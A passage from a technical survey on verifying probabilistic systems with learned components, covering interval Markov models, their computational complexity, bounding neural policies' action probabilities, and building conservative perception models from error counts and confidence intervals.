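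Their implemented algorithms handle only stable models, but these can be large. The tests covered drone models with up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and spacecraft models with up to 7,200 states and about 6 million transitions. Besides value iteration, they tried an exact method. It starts from an arbitrary choice by nature, finds the best policy against that choice, lets nature respond, and repeats. On a model with 1,600 states, this method converged after about five rounds, although each round took longer.

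So a tool's requirement for positive lower bounds now has a clear justification, and engineers know what they lose by dropping it, but they may not be able to meet it honestly. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from experience are naturally stable, because every observed step gets a positive probability. But a stable model must also give every other step an upper bound of zero, and a step missing from the data may still be possible. The interval that the data justify for an unobserved step often runs from zero to some small positive number.

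### What the answers cost

Tools mainly check these models against requirements written in PCTL or LTL. PCTL adds probabilities to CTL, so it can express requirements such as "with probability at least 0.99, the car stops within five steps". With LTL, the tools check the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an interval Markov chain have an implementation? | polynomial time |
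| Do several interval Markov chains have a common implementation? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is every implementation of one chain also an implementation of another? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does an IMDP satisfy a PCTL requirement? | polynomial time |
| Does an interval Markov chain satisfy an LTL requirement? | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential space |
| Can a policy for an IMDP guarantee an LTL requirement with probability 1? | 2EXPTIME-complete |

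The two EXPTIME results come from *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains* and match the results for modal transition systems. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) collect the known results for PCTL and for LTL on chains, and add that finding a policy that meets several objectives at once in an IMDP is PSPACE-hard.

The last row is from Bahmani and colleagues. Its lower bound comes from ordinary Markov decision processes, so exact probabilities would not avoid it. The difficulty comes from translating the LTL formula into an automaton. If the requirement is already a suitable automaton and the model is stable, deciding where success is certain or impossible takes polynomial time.

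### The links that separate intervals lose

An interval limits one probability at a time. Engineers often know more, for instance that two outcomes together have a probability of at least 0.2, which separate intervals for each outcome can't express.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions in a row. Random noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges. The first range takes the system into region 1 or 2, the second into region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. No range is certain to lead to a particular region, so all the lower bounds are zero. The upper bounds are 0.2 for regions 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others. These intervals allow a distribution with probability 0.2 on region 1, 0.4 on each of regions 2 and 3, and zero on the rest. The real system can't have this distribution, because the fifth range always takes it into region 5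 or 6.

If regions 5 and 6 are the goal, the intervals therefore guarantee only a probability of at least 0 of reaching it in the next step, when the correct guarantee is at least 0.2. They also turn a requirement about the two regions together into two optional steps.

A constraint Markov chain removes this limitation by placing a joint condition on the probabilities out of a state. Benveniste, Larsen and Raclet explain in *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Interfaces* (2020) that the conditions are polynomials in the probabilities, which keeps the theory workable. For the six regions, the missing condition is *p*₅ + *p*₆ ≥ 0.2, where *p*₅ and *p*₆ are the probabilities of regions 5 and 6.

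Conditions with products become necessary when two random components run side by side. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, independently of each other. Multiplying the extremes gives an interval for each joint result:

| Joint result | Interval | A distribution it allows |
|---|---|---|
| both miss | [0.01, 0.09] | 0.09 |
| only the camera misses | [0.07, 0.27] | 0.27 |
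| only the radar misses | [0.07, 0.27] | 0.07 |
| neither misses | [0.49, 0.81] | 0.57 |

The distribution in the last column fits all four intervals and adds up to 1, but it gives the camera a probability of 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36 of missing, which the camera's specification rules out. An exact description needs limits on such sums and a condition for independence, namely that the first probability times the last equals the product of the middle two. No set of intervals can express this polynomial equation.

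This is a loss for anyone who wants to describe components separately and combine them later, since composition was straightforward for modal transition systems. Constraint Markov chains support parallel composition and can also combine several specifications of the same component. Hashemi and colleagues mention two other ways to avoid the problem. One keeps the steps that components take together separate from the steps with uncertain probabilities. The other uses models in continuous time, where each step has a rate instead of a probability. Rates don't have to add up to 1, so intervals of rates compose well.

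Interval chains and constraint chains don't specify which actions a component must offer. Abstract probabilistic automata apply the polynomial conditions to systems with both actions and chance, and can mark an action as required or optional. For example, a specification could make sending a refund optional for the refund assistant, but require any refund it sends to go through with probability at least 0.99. Benveniste and colleagues propose another way to combine actions and chance, modal mixed interfaces, which they say have a much cleaner notion of parallel composition than constraint Markov chains.

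General polynomial conditions are hard to compute with, so Gracia and Lahijanian look for richer models that still take little computation. Their multi-interval model adds bounds for chosen groups of states, such as regions 5 and 6 together. Its precision depends on the choice of groups, and nobody knows in general how to choose them. Each update also now requires solving a linear program.

Their other proposal, a set-valued model, gives each group a single probability, which can be split in any way among the group's members. For the six regions, each neighbouring pair gets probability 0.2. The worst case is then easy to compute by multiplying each group's probability by the value of its worst member and adding the results. With regions 5 and 6 as the goal, only the last pair lies entirely within the goal, so the guarantee is 0.2, which is correct. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the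 same division of states and the same noise, the set-valued model is always at least as precise as the multi-interval one, whichever groups the latter uses.

In their experiments the gain was sometimes large. These are the figures for interval and set-valued models in three of the test cases, each at the finest division they tried:

| Test case | States | Average gap between the bounds | Minutes to compute the bounds |
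|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle in two dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 against 0.020 | 16.9 against 4.5 |
| vehicle in three dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 against 0.260 | 6.8 against 24.4 |
| heating of four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 against 0.021 | 1.1 against 6.8 |

For the vehicle in three dimensions, the guaranteed chance of success, averaged over a sample of starting states, rose from 0.48 to 0.71. In simulation the two controllers succeeded about 88% and 91% of the time, so most of the improvement was in what could be proved rather than in how the vehicle drove. The multi-interval model exceeded the six-hour limit on this case. The times come from MATLAB code written for the comparison. Fast software exists for interval models but not yet for the others.

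The set-valued model is precise because it uses knowledge that may not be available for a black box. Gracia and Lahijanian assume that the engineer knows the probability distribution of the noise and can compute which regions each range of noise can lead to. Someone who has only counted a detector's errors doesn't have this information.

Links between probabilities in different states are harder to keep than links within one state. Hashemi and colleagues describe a network of sensors that send messages over one unreliable channel. The chance of losing a message is a single unknown number that appears throughout the model, but an IMDP treats each appearance as a separate unknown, so nature can make the channel good in one state and bad in the next. Badings explains that tools accept this assumption, known as rectangularity, because most problems for these models are NP-hard without it.

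A parametric Markov chain keeps such links by using the same variable wherever the unknown number appears. Bart and colleagues combine the two ideas in chains whose intervals can have variables as their ends, and translate questions about them into constraints for a standard solver. For checking whether an implementation exists, their translation grows in proportion to the model, while the earlier one grew exponentially, though solving the constraints is still the hard part. For parametric models with actions, Berthon and colleagues report that reachability questions are in NP when the number of variables is fixed. When it isn't, most problems become as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

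## How are the intervals computed when a policy's weights are available?

An engineer who has a policy's weights can compute the exact probability of each action in a given state by running the network on that state. But a car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so the engineer still has to group states into regions and give each action a range of probabilities that covers every state in the region. The intervals come entirely from this grouping and contain no sampling error, so having the weights is the best case for building an interval model of a learned component.

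Bacci and Parker (2022) developed this method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for policies that choose their actions at random. In one of their tests, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. At each step the policy chooses between accelerating and braking, both at 1 m/s². The policy fails if the car hits the one ahead. The method computes an upper bound on the chance of failure within *k* steps, from any starting state in a given range.

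### From regions to a bound on failure

Besides the weights, the engineer needs a model of how each action changes the state. In Bacci and Parker's version this motion is deterministic and the policy sees the true state, so the only chance comes from the policy's own choices. The construction has five steps:

1. Take a region of starting states and cut it into pieces.
2. For each piece and each action, compute the lowest and highest probability with which the policy takes that action anywhere in the piece.
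3. For each piece and each action, compute a new region that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. Add a step from the old region to the new one, with the interval from step 2. If two actions lead to the same new region, add their intervals.
5. Treat the new regions in the same way until the model covers *k* steps. Count a region as a failure if any state in it is one.

The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) in which the choice at each state is which piece the car is in, rather than whether to accelerate or brake. The model doesn't record which piece the real car is in, so robust value iteration assumes the worst piece and the worst probabilities within the intervals. Any real run corresponds to one way of making these choices, so the computed failure probability is at least as high as the real one.

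The same model can't prove that a policy is dangerous. A region with one failure state and many safe ones counts as a failure, so the model can predict a collision where the real car would be safe.

These models also avoid the problem of zero lower bounds, because the policies turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives an action probability zero. Every step therefore has a positive lower bound, and the models are stable in the sense that Bahmani and colleagues require.

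### Bounding the network over a piece

In the networks that Bacci and Parker use, each hidden neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get *a*, then outputs *z* = max(*a*, 0). The last layer produces one number for each action.

To find the highest value that one of these numbers can reach, the method solves an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the state and the value of every neuron. The borders of the piece and the weighted sums are linear constraints. The function max(*a*, 0) is not linear, but a variable *d* that can only be 0 or 1 takes care of it. If *M* is a number larger than any value that can arise, the constraints for one neuron are

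0 ≤ *z* − *a* ≤ *M* × *d*  and  0 ≤ *z* ≤ *M* × (1 − *d*).

If *d* = 0, the first constraint forces *z* to equal *a*, and the second allows this only if *a* is not negative. If *d* = 1, the second constraint forces *z* to be 0, and the first allows this only if *a* is not positive. Together, the two constraints permit exactly the values the network computes.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers can find its true maximum. Each piece needs two programs per action, one for the maximum and one for the minimum. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 binary variables, which allow up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

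The final step turns limits on the outputs into limits on the probabilities. Softmax gives action *j* the probability

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₘ)),

which rises with the action's own output and falls as any other output rises. The upper bound therefore puts the action's own output at its highest value and all the others at their lowest. The lower bound does the reverse.

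Suppose there are two actions and both outputs lie between 0 and 1. The highest probability of either action is *e* / (*e* + 1), or about 0.73, and the lowest is 1 / (1 + *e*), or about 0.27. (The formula printed in the paper sets the other outputs to 1 minus their lowest values. Here that would give an upper bound of 0.5, which is too low.)

The interval can be wider than the true range of probabilities, because the two outputs may not reach their extremes in the same state. If the outputs were always equal, each action would have probability 0.5 throughout the piece, but the calculation would still return 0.27 to 0.73. Bacci and Parker bound each output separately. With only two actions, the probability depends on the difference between the outputs, and the same kind of program could bound that difference directly.

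### Splitting a piece whose interval is too wide

The engineer sets a limit on the width of the intervals. The interval in the example is 0.46 wide, so it meets a limit of 0.5 but not one of 0.33.

Suppose that as the car's speed rises across the piece, the output for accelerating falls steadily from 1 to 0 and the output for braking rises from 0 to 1. If the engineer cuts the piece at the middle speed, the output for accelerating lies between 0.5 and 1 in the slower half, and the output for braking lies between 0 and 0.5. The probability of accelerating is then between 0.50 and 0.73 in the slower half and between 0.27 and 0.50 in the faster half, so each interval is half as wide as the one for the uncut piece.

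Real policies vary less regularly, so where a piece is cut matters. Bacci and Parker run the network on 1,000 random states in the piece and look for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely. A minimum size prevents very thin slices.

The samples also save time, because if the probabilities at the sampled states differ by more than the limit, the piece needs splitting and the integer programs don't have to be solved. Otherwise, a state that wasn't sampled may still bring the difference above the limit, and only solving the programs can rule that out. Someone who could query the policy but not see its weights could do every part of the splitting except this check.

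### How much the bound depends on the model

Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers. Each layer had 32 neurons for a bouncing ball and 64 for the cruise control and a pendulum. They allowed three hours per run on a desktop computer, and building the model took most of that time. The horizons they report range from 6 to 20 steps and are mostly the longest that fit within the limit.

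They varied three settings. The first is the shape of the regions. Rectangles limit each variable separately, while octagons also limit sums and differences of two variables, so their edges can run diagonally. The second is the permitted width of the intervals. The third is whether to merge a new region into an older one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but less precise. These are some of the results for cruise control over seven steps:

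| Shape | Permitted width | Merging | States in the model | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

The bound fell from 0.62 to 0.031 because the model became tighter, not because the policy became safer. The true probability of failure is at most 0.031 and could be much lower. Changing only the shape, from rectangles to octagons, reduced the bound from 0.62 to 0.12 in almost the same time. More general shapes, with edges chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries, did worse than octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that these shapes grouped together areas so large that they eventually overlapped with the failure states.

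A loose bound can be misleading. In the bouncing ball example, the policy has to hit the ball often enough to keep it bouncing. For the larger of two sets of starting states, rectangles with merging gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the chance of failure within 20 steps. Octagons gave a bound of 0, which proves that the policy never fails in that time.

For the pendulum, which has three actions and strongly non-linear motion, the bound over six steps was 0.057. The computation did not finish in time with narrower intervals or other shapes.

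The short horizons also limit what the good results mean. The cruise-control tests include starts only 3 metres behind the lead car at 32 metres per second. A car closing at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to match the lead car's speed under full braking, so no policy could avoid a collision from that start. The bound can be as low as 0.031 only because the seven steps end before the collision.

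### Keeping a set of actions instead of an interval

Many policies always choose the same action in the same state, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) took them from faults, such as an action that fails to execute with a known probability. They split each region until the policy chose a single action throughout each piece. The remaining probabilities were exact, so an ordinary Markov decision process was enough.

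Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) allowed several actions per region in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. For each small box of states, or cell, a network verifier finds the set of all actions that the policy could choose somewhere in the cell, and the calculation then assumes the worst of them. These are the actions the policy may take in the cell. If there is only one, the policy must take it. This method would not work for Bacci and Parker's random policies, because softmax gives every action a positive probability in every state, so every set would contain all the actions.

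The policies in this study advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and chooses among nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb". The aircraft's motion is random, partly because a pilot in the model who gets an alert accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The result is therefore a probability of a near-collision, even though the description of the policy contains no probabilities.

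Before calling the verifier, the method evaluates the network at the corners of a cell. If the network's advice differs between corners, the method splits the cell immediately. This reduced the time to map the policies from an estimated four and a half hours with small cells of equal size to about 11 minutes.

Even with the policy known this well, the upper bound on the probability of a near-collision was still an uninformative 1 in a simplified test where the other aircraft descends at a fixed rate. In the model, each random outcome led to the most dangerous cell it could reach from any point in the current cell. Splitting the cells where this worst-case assumption mattered most lowered the bound to 0.0305, with 8.9 million cells. Further splitting to separate the policy's actions lowered it only to 0.0268 and took four times as long. In this case, most of the looseness came from the motion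 of the aircraft, which an engineer would have to model with or without the weights.

For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved a bound of 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft pass each other. The computation took about ten days on nine cores. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473, fairly close to estimates from simulation. Using the method early in the project, they also found an error in how they had generated the policy.

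### When one unknown input sets all the probabilities

In some systems, a learned model computes the probabilities of a Markov chain from an input that stays the same for the whole run. For example, a hospital might predict a patient's chances of recovery and relapse from the patient's age. These chances all depend on the same age, but separate intervals don't capture that dependence, just as they don't for sensors that share one unreliable channel.

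Suppose the chance of dying in the first year is *x*, the chance of dying in the second is 0.5 − *x*, and *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on the patient. If we treat the years separately, the chance of surviving each is at least 0.5, so we can guarantee only a 0.25 chance of surviving both. But no patient has the highest risk in both years, and the true chance of surviving both, (1 − *x*)(0.5 + *x*), is never below 0.5.

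*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) keeps this link by writing the learned model and the chain as one optimisation problem. The chance of eventually reaching a bad state is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible step by the chance of reaching the bad state from there, then adding the results. Both factors depend on the unknown input, so the problem is bilinear, which is harder to solve than a linear one. The method first computes separate intervals for the learned outputs and the values in the chain, which narrow the solver's search. The solver then finds the exact worst case.

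When the learned model was a decision tree of depth 8, the intervals cut the average solving time from 665 seconds to 1.7. Without the intervals, the solver timed out on every neural network, even those with a single hidden layer of five neurons. With them, it solved all the cases with one hidden layer and most of those with two, but often timed out on two layers of 20 neurons. In a case study on survivors of cardiac arrest, the chain had 20 states, but the learned part was a decision tree that set only the starting probabilities, which makes the problem considerably easier.

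### How large a policy the methods can handle now

Bacci and Parker's largest networks had 128 hidden neurons, and each network in the aircraft study had 125. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, a form of bound propagation that limits each neuron's output by two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. These limits are looser than those from an integer program, but a graphics processor can compute them for tens of thousands of regions at once and split any that are still undecided. An IMDP can be built from any valid limits on the outputs, so bound propagation could replace the integer programs there. Maaz and Chan suggest using it in their method too.

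The gain is clear when the question is only whether a system can reach an unsafe state, with no probabilities involved. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Closing the Loop*, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural controllers. The method proved six of the eight requirements that hold, and computed the reachable states in the four problems whose requirements are false. It solved a cruise-control problem with six variables and 50 steps in half a second, while two older tools based on integer programs took 12 and 111 seconds. On a model of a simple vehicle, it took 79 seconds, while the same two tools took more than one hour and more than four hours. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 variables and 50 steps.

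Another approach to random systems trains a second network, called a certificate, instead of using an IMDP. The certificate assigns each state a positive number that on average never rises as the system runs. If every unsafe state's number is at least a million times the starting state's, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses logarithms to handle such large ratios and verifies success probabilities of up to 99.9999%. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such certificates move the burden of verification instead of removing it. Somebody still has to prove that the certificate has the required property in every state.

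The survey names scale as the main obstacle to proofs over many steps and finds no standard benchmarks for such proofs. It lists transformers as an open problem because their attention computation is not made of straight-line pieces, as max(*a*, 0) is, and because they act on histories of varying length.

The networks in current tests are still small. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls a policy large if it has twice as many neurons as the competition's own controller. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for methods that track all reachable states at hundreds of neurons, and considers direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. It instead has the large planner propose a path and a small, verified controller follow it. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification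 of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) covers robots that act on camera images. Error in the bounds builds up layer by layer in a large network, so the paper computes bounds only for a small network at the end, which chooses the action from a short summary of the image.

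## How are the intervals estimated when only inputs and outputs can be seen?

Without the weights, an engineer has to run the component on inputs with known correct answers and count its errors. The usual record of such a test is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true state and a column for each answer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used one to model TaxiNet, the network that locates an aeroplane on a taxiway. Their test set had 11,108 labelled pictures, with these counts for the aeroplane's heading:

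| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, the network recognises a straight heading with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. A second matrix covers position. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities and added simple models of the controller and the aeroplane. The result was an ordinary Markov chain. The chain's size doesn't depend on the network's, and a model checker could analyse 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds.

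### How measured rates can make a system look safe

A measured error rate can be too low by luck, most clearly when the count is zero. The aeroplane is in the leftmost band in 398 of the pictures, and the network never placed it on the right in those. The chain therefore treats this error as impossible, but the standard 95% interval for its rate runs up to about 0.9%.

This matters when the aeroplane is in that band and heading straight, because a left turn then takes it off the taxiway. In the chain, the controller turns left only if the network reports both "centre" (probability 0.382) and "heading right" (probability 0.021), which happens about 0.8% of the time. If the network can also report that the aeroplane is on the right 0.9% of the time, most of those reports lead to a left turn too, and the risk of leaving the taxiway rises to about 1.4% per step.

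Păsăreanu and colleagues knew of the problem and also used a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final risk. The tool treats each unknown probability as a single variable throughout the model, so it keeps links that an interval model loses. However, it could not handle more than four steps in two hours, and even for four they had to leave out the errors with a count of zero. In the one comparison they could make, over three steps, leaving out these errors changed the result very little.

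### From counts to intervals in three steps

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* puts the intervals into the model itself, so that ordinary IMDP tools can do the rest. It deals with a detector that either reports an obstacle or doesn't. The data consist of true distances, each with the detector's report at that distance. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins. Each bin becomes one state of the detector's model.
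2. In each bin, count how often the detector reported the obstacle and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen each interval to allow for differences between distances in the same bin.

The confidence level in step 2 describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If many engineers each collected their own data and computed a 95% interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. The paper uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, for which this holds at every sample size, while for many textbook formulas it holds only approximately. The upper limit for a miss rate is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer would be 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more would be 2.5%.

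Suppose the detector misses nothing in 300 independent trials in one bin. If its true miss probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance equal to 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.012, so the interval runs from 0 to about 1.2%.

A model with 50 bins needs all 50 intervals to be correct. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 8%. The engineer can control this with the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are related. To keep the chance of any error to at most 5%, the engineer allows each interval a 0.05/50 = 0.001 chance of being wrong. The equation for a bin without misses becomes (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.0005, and the upper limit rises to about 2.5%.

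The number of bins has little effect on the limit as long as each bin has 300 trials. With 1,000 bins, the limit is only about 3.5%.

Step 3 is necessary because the interval from step 2 covers only the average detection probability in the bin. A detector might recognise the obstacle 60% of the time at the near end of a bin and 40% at the far end. A narrow interval around the average of 50% contains neither figure, so the real detector's behaviour would fall outside the model at both ends.

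To estimate how much the probability changes within a bin, the method fits a logistic curve to the whole data set. This S-shaped curve rises or falls steadily between 0 and 1. The method takes the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in each bin, subtracts it from the lower limit and adds it to the upper one. It applies the full difference on both sides because the average may lie close to either end of the true range.

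The tool also needs lower bounds above zero. Replacing a 0 with a tiny positive number does little harm here, because the car always stops or crashes within a limited number of steps.

### The guarantee and its assumption

The theorem in *Conservative Perception Models* requires that the model of the controller and the car's motion be conservative, and that the widening in each bin be at least as large as the true change in detection probability across that bin. If both conditions hold and the engineer has chosen an overall confidence of 95%, the car's true chance of staying safe lies between the lowest and highest chances that the model checker computes, with probability at least 95%.

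Data can't confirm the second condition, because a bin contains infinitely many distances and a log has at most a few readings at any one of them. For example, if a reflection blinds the detector between 31.2 and 31.4 metres, the fitted logistic curve passes smoothly over this range because it can't dip, and the widening doesn't account for the failure. Narrower bins might reveal this failure, but not one confined to a still smaller range. The paper reports that the assumption largely held in its case studies and leaves a theoretical investigation to future work.

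The binomial formula also assumes that the readings are independent, which successive frames from the same drive are not.

### The braking car

In the experiments, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and has to stop at least 5 metres short of it. At each moment the car can brake only if the detector reports the obstacle.

The first detector was synthetic, so its true detection probabilities were known. They followed a logistic curve, from about 18% at 50 metres through 50% at 35 metres to 95% at 5 metres. The second was YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Its intervals came from 181,000 readings taken over 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. With the braking system switched on, 330 of another 500 drives ended in a crash, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.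 The experiment tests whether each kind of model allows for a crash probability this high.

| Method | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| all three steps | contained the true safety probability at every bin width | contained it at every bin width |
| no widening | contained it only for very small bins | contained it only for small bins |
| measured rates without intervals | much like "no widening", with narrower ranges | never contained it |
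| confidence limits of the logistic curve | almost the same as using the true probabilities | failed for small bins |

The last row shows why the method doesn't simply use the fitted curve as its model. The curve's confidence limits allow for uncertainty about which logistic curve is right, but not for the possibility that the truth isn't a logistic curve. Using the fitted curve looked excellent with the synthetic detector because the truth there was a logistic curve, which it wasn't with YOLO11.

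The full method's bounds on safety, by contrast, were very loose for wide bins. With the synthetic detector, the bounds still contained the true value when the experimenters applied only 70% of the widening, so some of the widening was unnecessary in that case.

The intervals describe only the detector, so an engineer can reuse them after changing the brakes. Running 500 drives with the real braking system gave a crash probability to within about four percentage points without a model, but that estimate applies only to one starting distance, one speed and one controller.

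A model can also bound much smaller probabilities. Suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. If the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is at most 1 in 64,000. Showing this by driving, with 95% confidence, would take about 236,000 drives without a crash, while the 50 bins needed 15,000 readings. This reduction depends heavily on the misses being independent.

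### Choosing the size of the bins

For a fixed amount of data, small bins contain few readings, so their confidence intervals are wide. Large bins have narrow confidence intervals but need more widening. The following invented case uses the synthetic detector's curve, with 8,000 readings spread evenly over 40 metres and 95% confidence overall. The last three columns give the number of percentage points that the method adds on each side of the measured rate, for a bin centred on 35 metres:

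| Bin width | Readings per bin | For sampling error | For change within the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 200 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 2 m | 400 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 4 m | 800 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15 |
| 8 m | 1,600 | 3.2 | 19.7 | 23 |

The best of these widths is 2 metres. With four times as much data, the sampling error would halve and 1 metre would be slightly better. The curve is steepest at 35 metres, so wider bins would be adequate at distances where it is flatter. *Conservative Perception Models* also compared different ways of placing the boundaries between bins, and the choice had little or no effect on the results.

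The trade-off gets worse when the detection probability depends on more than distance. Twenty bins for distance and twenty for viewing angle make 400 bins, and each needs its own readings.

### Checking the intervals in new conditions

An interval describes the conditions in which somebody collected the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a way to check an existing IMDP against data from a new environment. The check has four steps for each state of the model:

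1. Start with a belief that treats all possible sets of error probabilities as equally likely.
2. Update the belief with the new data. In the paper's example, the estimation errors fall into 11 classes. The starting belief counts as one observation of each class, so new counts of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 in the first five classes become 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8, and the empty classes stay at 1.
3. Draw many random sets of error probabilities from the updated belief.
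4. Count the proportion of these sets that fall inside the IMDP's intervals. This is the state's conformance.

The result is a two-part claim, such as a 70% probability that the new environment fits the model and, if it does, a success rate of at least 90%. Wider intervals make a fit more likely but lower the minimum success rate.

The paper tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a point on a map while its estimate of the point's position is noisy. The model had 576 square tiles with 200 readings in each. Conformance was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original conditions, and 0.0000 in each of ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias.

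This apparently perfect separation involved biased environments that were easy to detect. Even the smallest bias, 2.45 units, was larger than the 2-unit distance from the goal that counted as success, and it cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. The experimenters left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. An engineer would probably most need to detect this kind of gradual change.

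The reported conformance is also the median over all states. The paper doesn't use the lowest score because states with little new data score very low for that reason alone. But with 576 tiles, 287 could have a conformance of zero while the median stayed above zero, and those could be the tiles where the agent is about to crash. The theorem about new environments requires the whole model to fit, which a median doesn't measure.

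The second test was a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy pictures. The model guaranteed a success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both, the car was already well up the final slope at or near top speed. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is scale, especially for motion as non-linear as this.

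### A separate model for each condition

An engineer who knows which conditions to expect can build a model for each. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divides the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

The paper then computed the highest probability that the aeroplane makes a serious error within 40 steps, if it starts on the centre line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

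| Lighting | Highest error probability |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |
| one model for all the pictures | 0.307 |

The pooled model overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It treats the lighting as if it were drawn independently at each step, but a real aeroplane in the dark at one step will probably still be in the dark at the next.

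If the order of conditions is unknown in advance, the method searches for a limit on the aeroplane's starting position that both kinds of 20-step stretch preserve, and that keeps the error probability in each stretch below some number. For TaxiNet, it found such a limit with an error probability of at most 0.306 per stretch. After *k* stretches in any order, the total error probability is therefore at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ. This bound is valid but not very useful, since it is 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five.

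The paper uses measured rates without intervals, even though dividing the data increases sampling error. In the earlier example of 50 bins with 300 clean readings each, suppose half the readings in every bin came from bright scenes and half from dark ones. Splitting them by brightness gives 100 intervals, each estimated from 150 readings, and raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 2.5% to 5.4%. Somebody also has to list the conditions in advance.

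### Combining tests with proofs and assumptions

An engineer rarely has to treat every part of a system as a black box. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of evidence about assume-guarantee contracts. Simulated tests give a lower limit on the probability that a contract holds, calculated from a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, if 300 runs produce no failures, the probability is at least 99% with 95% confidence. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean gives a probability of 1. For an assumption, such as a manufacturer's figure, the engineer assigns the probability and confidence.

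To combine two contracts, the tool adds their failure probabilities (the union bound) and multiplies their confidences. In their example of automatic braking, Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car by a given amount with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence. Suppose tests show that the perception system is accurate with a probability of at least 98%, at 99% confidence. The failure probabilities of 1% and 2% add up to 3%, so both contracts hold with a probability of at least 97%, at a confidence of 0.999 × 0.99 = 98.9%.

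Multiplying the confidences requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. This assumption hardly matters here, because the union bound doesn't need it and also gives 98.9% from the two chances of being wrong (0.1% and 1%).

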